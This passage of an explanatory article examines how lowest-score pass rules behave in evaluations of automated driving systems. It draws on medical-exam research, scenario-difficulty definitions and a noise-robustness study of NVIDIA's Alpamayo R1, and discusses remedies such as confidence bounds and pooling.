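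Homer (2026), in *A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement*, compared fixed and adjusted minimums on 32,234 results. Under the fixed minimum, 10.6% of candidates would have failed on the station requirement alone, compared with 5.9% under the adjusted one. The adjusted minimum raised the overall pass rate from 59.0% to 63.7%, though the data don't show whether the additional doctors who passed are good ones. The results do show that the number of people who fail a fixed minimum can vary for reasons unrelated to their ability. A 95% minimum at a "hard" level has the same weakness if one laboratory's hard cases are harder than another's.

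Exam researchers mostly conclude that a separate minimum should be a secondary check. An earlier review of the British exam, the GMC's *Report of analyses of PLAB Part 2 to the General Medical Council*, found the count of stations passed good enough for that purpose but not reproducible enough for deciding who may practise. In American bar exams, according to The Bar Examiner, the written part has a reliability of at most 0.82, below the 0.90 that examiners normally want for such decisions. Most jurisdictions therefore use the combined total rather than a separate pass mark for the written part.

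*Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* reports that educators in healthcare often believe strongly that a student should pass every paper, and that strong papers shouldn't make up for weak ones. Homer and Russell (2021), in *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*, think this is partly because exam designers doubt that their total score captures everything that matters. They add that the case for separate minimums is strongest when the exam tests clearly different skills. By that reasoning, separate minimums make more sense for pedestrians and motorway merging than for medium cut-ins and slightly harder ones.

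### Who draws the hardest level

If a system's score falls steadily as conditions get harder, its lowest score is its score at the hardest level tested, so the result depends on which level the evaluators choose as the hardest.

In a cut-in at a closing speed of 5 metres per second, a car that takes 0.3 seconds to react closes 1.5 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at the dry-road limit of 7.06 m/s², it needs another 1.8 metres, so it avoids a collision only if the gap is at least 3.3 metres. If one laboratory tests no gaps shorter than 3.5 metres, the car scores 100% at every level, but if another adds a level with gaps of 2 to 3 metres, the car's lowest score is zero. Both results are correct, and if cut-ins that close make up one situation in 10,000, the two laboratories' exposure-weighted averages will differ by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

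Splitting a level can also lower the lowest score, but it can never raise it. A level's score is a weighted average of the scores of its parts, and the lowest part can't be above the average. In an earlier example, a hard level with a score of 97% combined cut-ins at 99% and pedestrians at night at 79%. Scoring the two groups separately lowers the lowest score by 18 points, with the same car and the same runs. The exposure-weighted average stays the same, because the exposures of the two parts add up to the exposure of the original level.

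When the levels are split until each contains one case, the lowest score is 100% if the system passes every case and zero if it fails any.

Using more levels also leaves fewer runs for each, which lowers the measured minimum further. The table shows the effect when a tester divides 500 runs evenly among the levels and the system's true score is 95% at every level.

| Number of levels | Runs per level | Average of the lowest measured score |
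|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 100 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 50 | 89.9% |
| 50 | 10 | 75.2% |

Scores from two test schemes with different numbers of levels are not comparable, even if both use the lowest-score rule. A maker would prefer a few broad levels for its own system and many narrow ones for a competitor's.

Splitting sometimes reveals a real danger, as it does with the pedestrians at night, but the lowest score alone can't distinguish a real weakness from an unlucky group of ten runs.

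### What makes one case harder than another

Testers could limit these choices by agreeing on what "harder" means, but they haven't yet. Zhou and colleagues found that every earlier review they examined cited a lack of standard measures for the quality of test scenarios.

One approach is to ask experts. Ponn, Breitfuß and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, scored motorway scenes on 13 features, such as how predictable the surrounding vehicles were and how much of the view they blocked. They set the weights from a survey of 25 safety specialists and gave each scene the score of its most complex moment. The specialists' opinions about the features didn't quite match their ratings of 20 filmed scenes, so the researchers had to compromise between the two. A tester can apply the resulting scale before any car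 has driven the scene. But the scale summarizes opinion and assumes that scenes that look complex to people are difficult for machines.

Scenarios can also be ranked by logical implication. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) counts one scenario as more difficult than another if success in the first implies success in the second. On its own, this definition depends on how cars actually perform. The same group's review of test methods avoids this by comparing the safe responses available in each case. Case X is harder than case Y if every manoeuvre that is safe in X is also safe in Y, but not the other way round.

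Suppose a car has to join a main road, giving way to an approaching vehicle, and a stationary vehicle is further along the car's route. The car can wait, which is safe if it has room to stop before the junction. Or it can go first, which is safe if it reaches the meeting point before the approaching vehicle and can still stop behind the stationary one. If going first takes 3 seconds and the approaching vehicle drives at the speed limit of 14 metres per second, that vehicle must be at least 42 metres away for the car to go first safely. If the car reaches the meeting point at 7 metres per second and can brake at 5 m/s², it also needs at least 4.9 metres of clear road beyond that point. Moving either vehicle closer can only remove safe responses, so it never makes the case easier.

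This definition gives a precise limit for the hardest case in which going first is still safe, but it doesn't put every case in order. A case with 50 metres and 5 metres of room is neither harder nor easier than one with 45 metres and 8 metres. The order also applies only to cases with the same road layout, so it can't be used to judge whether a pedestrian at night is harder than a merge. Anyone who wants three or five levels for a whole city still has to group cases that can't be compared under the definition.

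### Cases that nobody could survive

The hardest level also needs an upper limit, because a test with one impossible case gives every system a lowest score of zero. The earlier figure of 6.3 m/s² for a cut-in at 2 metres, with a closing speed of 5 metres per second, applies only if the car brakes at once. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, only 1 metre is left and the car would need to brake at 12.5 m/s², which is impossible. Whether this case belongs in the test depends on how much reaction time the authority thinks is reasonable. If testers wrongly included a rare case like this, the average would barely change, but the lowest score could drop to zero.

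Impossible cases are common in published tests. In their review, Li and colleagues cite an analysis of one scenario generator in which other vehicles were responsible for 151 of 192 accidents. Another method placed vehicles at random and drove them at constant speed, and those vehicles were at fault in all 1,109 accidents. Li and colleagues call a failure in an impossible case a false rejection. Their own tests use only cases in which every vehicle has a safe way to proceed.

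Calculating that limit requires knowing how well the vehicle under test accelerates and brakes, so the hardest cases for a loaded van would be easier than those for a sports car. This is reasonable for a certificate, as long as the van's operational design domain doesn't include places where it needs better acceleration or braking. It's a problem for a rating, because the van and the sports car could get the same lowest score on different tests even though the buyer would be safer in the sports car.

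### Systems that pass the hard case and fail the easy one

A driving program can pass a hard case and still fail easier ones, so testers who save most of their runs by concentrating on the hardest feasible cases may miss failures. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving programs in merges, lane changes and junctions, starting from the hardest feasible case and then moving the other vehicles further away. Five of the eight programs failed some easier cases after passing harder ones, in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases for the types of scenario affected.

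All four programs that use a single AI model from camera to steering did this, compared with one of the four built from separate modules. In one of the odder reversals, an AI program merged safely in front of a vehicle 35 metres away, but waited when the researchers added a second vehicle behind it at 45 metres, which should have made no difference. Waiting is safe, so this was not a failure, but it shows that small, irrelevant changes affect what such a program does.

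The level with the lowest score may not be the hardest, as with Autoware.Universe in the Michigan test. A tester who looks only at the hardest level can then report a lowest score that is too high, whereas chance tends to make it too low.

### Seven clips and a noise limit

*When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) shows how all of these problems can occur together in tests of a real driving model. The model, Alpamayo R1, comes from the chip company NVIDIA, where both researchers work. It uses camera images to produce a planned path and a short written reason, such as slowing down because the vehicle ahead is braking. The researchers wanted to know how poor the images could get before the model drove noticeably worse.

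They took 1,996 clips of real driving and distorted each in eight ways: four strengths of random noise, a darker picture, a brighter one, and two densities of fog, for a total of 15,968 pairs of clip and distortion. Noise strength, σ, is the standard deviation of the random change to each pixel, and they tested values of 10, 30, 50 and 70. For each type of situation they measured the average error, which is the distance between the planned path and the path the car took. The noise limit is the highest σ at which this error stays within 15% of the error on clean images.

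| Situation | Clips | Complexity (1 = simplest) | Noise limit | 95% interval for the limit | Share of severe changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 213 | 1 | 50 | 10–70 | 2.9% |
| Nudging right | 7 | 2 | 30 | 30–70 | 13.6% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 3 | 50 | 30–70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 4 | 70 | 30–70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 5 | 70 | 50–70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 6 | 70 | 50–70 | 11.8% |
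| Intersection | 344 | 7 | 70 | 50–70 | 8.8% |

The noise limit for all situations together is 50. If a certificate allowed only one noise limit and took it from the worst situation, the limit would be 30. That situation is nudging right, for instance to get around a parked vehicle, and it accounts for seven of the 1,558 clips in the table. Without those seven clips, the lowest limit would be 50, the same as the overall one.

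The researchers don't treat the 30 as established. They resampled the clips 10,000 times to see how much each limit would vary, and the interval for nudging right runs from 30 to 70, the highest value tested. They call this uninformative and ask for at least 30 clips. But the low limit is plausible, since steering around a parked vehicle requires the model to locate lane markings to within centimetres, and noise blurs them. At the strongest noise, the average error for this category rose by 1.13 metres. The result therefore deserves some weight but should not be decisive.

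The overall limit is also fragile. At σ = 70, the average error over the classified clips was 2.214 metres, just above the 2.209 metres that the 15% rule allowed. If the average error had been 5 millimetres lower, the overall limit would have been 70 instead of 50. Averaging avoids the bias of a minimum, but with any pass mark, a tiny difference in error can still cause a large difference in the limit.

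Complexity was a poor guide to which situations would be fragile. The four most complex ones tolerated the strongest noise, and the simplest did not. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest, as a hypothesis for larger studies, that traffic lights and crossing vehicles stand out clearly even in a noisy picture, whereas judging the distance to the car ahead depends on finer detail. Part of the pattern may come from their rule, which allows a percentage increase in error. The model's error on clean images is 2.47 metres at stop signals and 1.31 metres when keeping in lane, so the rule permits an extra 37 centimetres in the first case and 20 in the second.

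A tester who ranked the situations by complexity and tested only the most complex ones would have reported a limit of 70 and missed the two well-sampled situations with a limit of 50. Nobody tested noise above 70, so the limits of the four tolerant situations could be higher.

The last column of the table shows severity. In 5,443 of the pairs, the distortion changed the model's written reason, and the planned path then moved about five times as far on average as in the other pairs. The researchers sorted these changes into six bands by size and counted the share in the top two. The share is about four times as high at stop signals as for keeping in lane, although the noise limit is looser at stop signals. They suggest that noise seldom makes the model misread a traffic signal, but that a switch between stopping and going changes the path a great deal. The worst situation therefore depends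 on whether the tester measures how soon the model degrades or how badly. The study covers only one model and one set of clips, and it has no data on collisions, so neither measure directly estimates harm.

### Remedies

Most of the defenders' remedies involve collecting more evidence before a level is allowed to decide the verdict.

The most direct way to account for sample size is to judge each level by a lower confidence bound instead of the raw score. If system B fails 3 of 100 hard runs, its measured score is 97%, but the lower bound at 95% confidence is 92.4%. An authority that requires the bound to meet a floor of 95% can't approve B yet. If B instead fails 12 of 400 runs, its measured score is still 97%, but the lower bound is just above 95%, so B passes. A system whose true score is below the floor at some level has at most a 5% chance of passing overall, however many levels are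 tested, because it must pass that level too.

Requiring a system to clear the bound at every level makes it harder for good systems to pass. An authority could instead refuse only systems whose results show that some level is below the floor, but it would then need to allow for the number of levels. With ten levels and a 5% risk at each of wrongly finding the system below the floor, a system exactly at the floor everywhere would have about a 40% chance of refusal. Cutting the risk at each level to 0.5% brings the total back to about 5%. Euro NCAP lets a stage borrow up to five points from a neighbouring stage, which is a rougher way to protect makers from an unlucky measurement.

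Confidence bounds can't make up for too little test data. If a certificate for Alpamayo R1 used the lower end of each interval, the noise limit would drop to 10, and it would be set by lane keeping, which has 213 clips. The right conclusion would be that nobody knows the limit well enough to certify one.

A minimum sample size keeps a handful of runs from deciding the lowest score, but using the same minimum for every level is hard to justify. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose a minimum of 30 clips. Turning right, with 40 clips, would meet it, even though its measured error fell as the noise got stronger, which they attribute to the small sample. The minimum should depend on the failure rate being claimed. Showing a failure rate below 5% takes about 60 runs without a failure, while showing one below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

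Möltner and colleagues mention an exam design that requires less testing, in which everyone takes a general test and only candidates near the pass mark take a second one. Car testers could similarly add runs only at levels where the first result is close to the floor. They would have to combine the new runs with the old ones and plan for the second analysis in advance, because a maker who can discard a bad result and start again has the same advantage as a student with unlimited retakes.

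Fixing the levels in advance deals with the choice of scale. The authority publishes the boundaries, the hardest feasible case and the number of runs before any testing, and uses them for every maker. Nobody can then split a level after seeing which cases a rival failed, or merge two levels to hide a weak one. The drawback is that testers sometimes discover a weakness that no published level covers. They can check a suspected weakness by running fresh cases of the same kind. If ten groups of 50 runs all have a true score of 95%, the lowest-scoring group averages 89.9% at first and 95% when retested, whereas a real weakness would still appear in the second test.

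Pooling is the remedy for levels that will always be thin. The tester combines a level's own result with the results of similar levels, as if these were worth a certain number of extra runs:

Pooled score = (n × own score + k × score of similar levels) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of runs at the level and k is the weight given to similar levels. Suppose a level scores 90% in 20 runs, similar levels score 98%, and k is 20. The pooled score is 94%. With 200 runs at 90%, the pooled score would be 90.7%, because a level's own results count for more as its number of runs grows.

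Using results from similar levels to estimate a level's score reduces the influence of luck, but it lets good results on those levels partly compensate for a weak one, which the lowest-score rule is meant to prevent. The choice of similar levels also matters. Pooling Alpamayo R1's seven clips of nudging right with its 213 clips of keeping in lane would give a result close to the figure for keeping in lane, with almost no information about how the system handles parked vehicles. The pooling would still look reasonable, because both tasks depend on seeing the lane markings.
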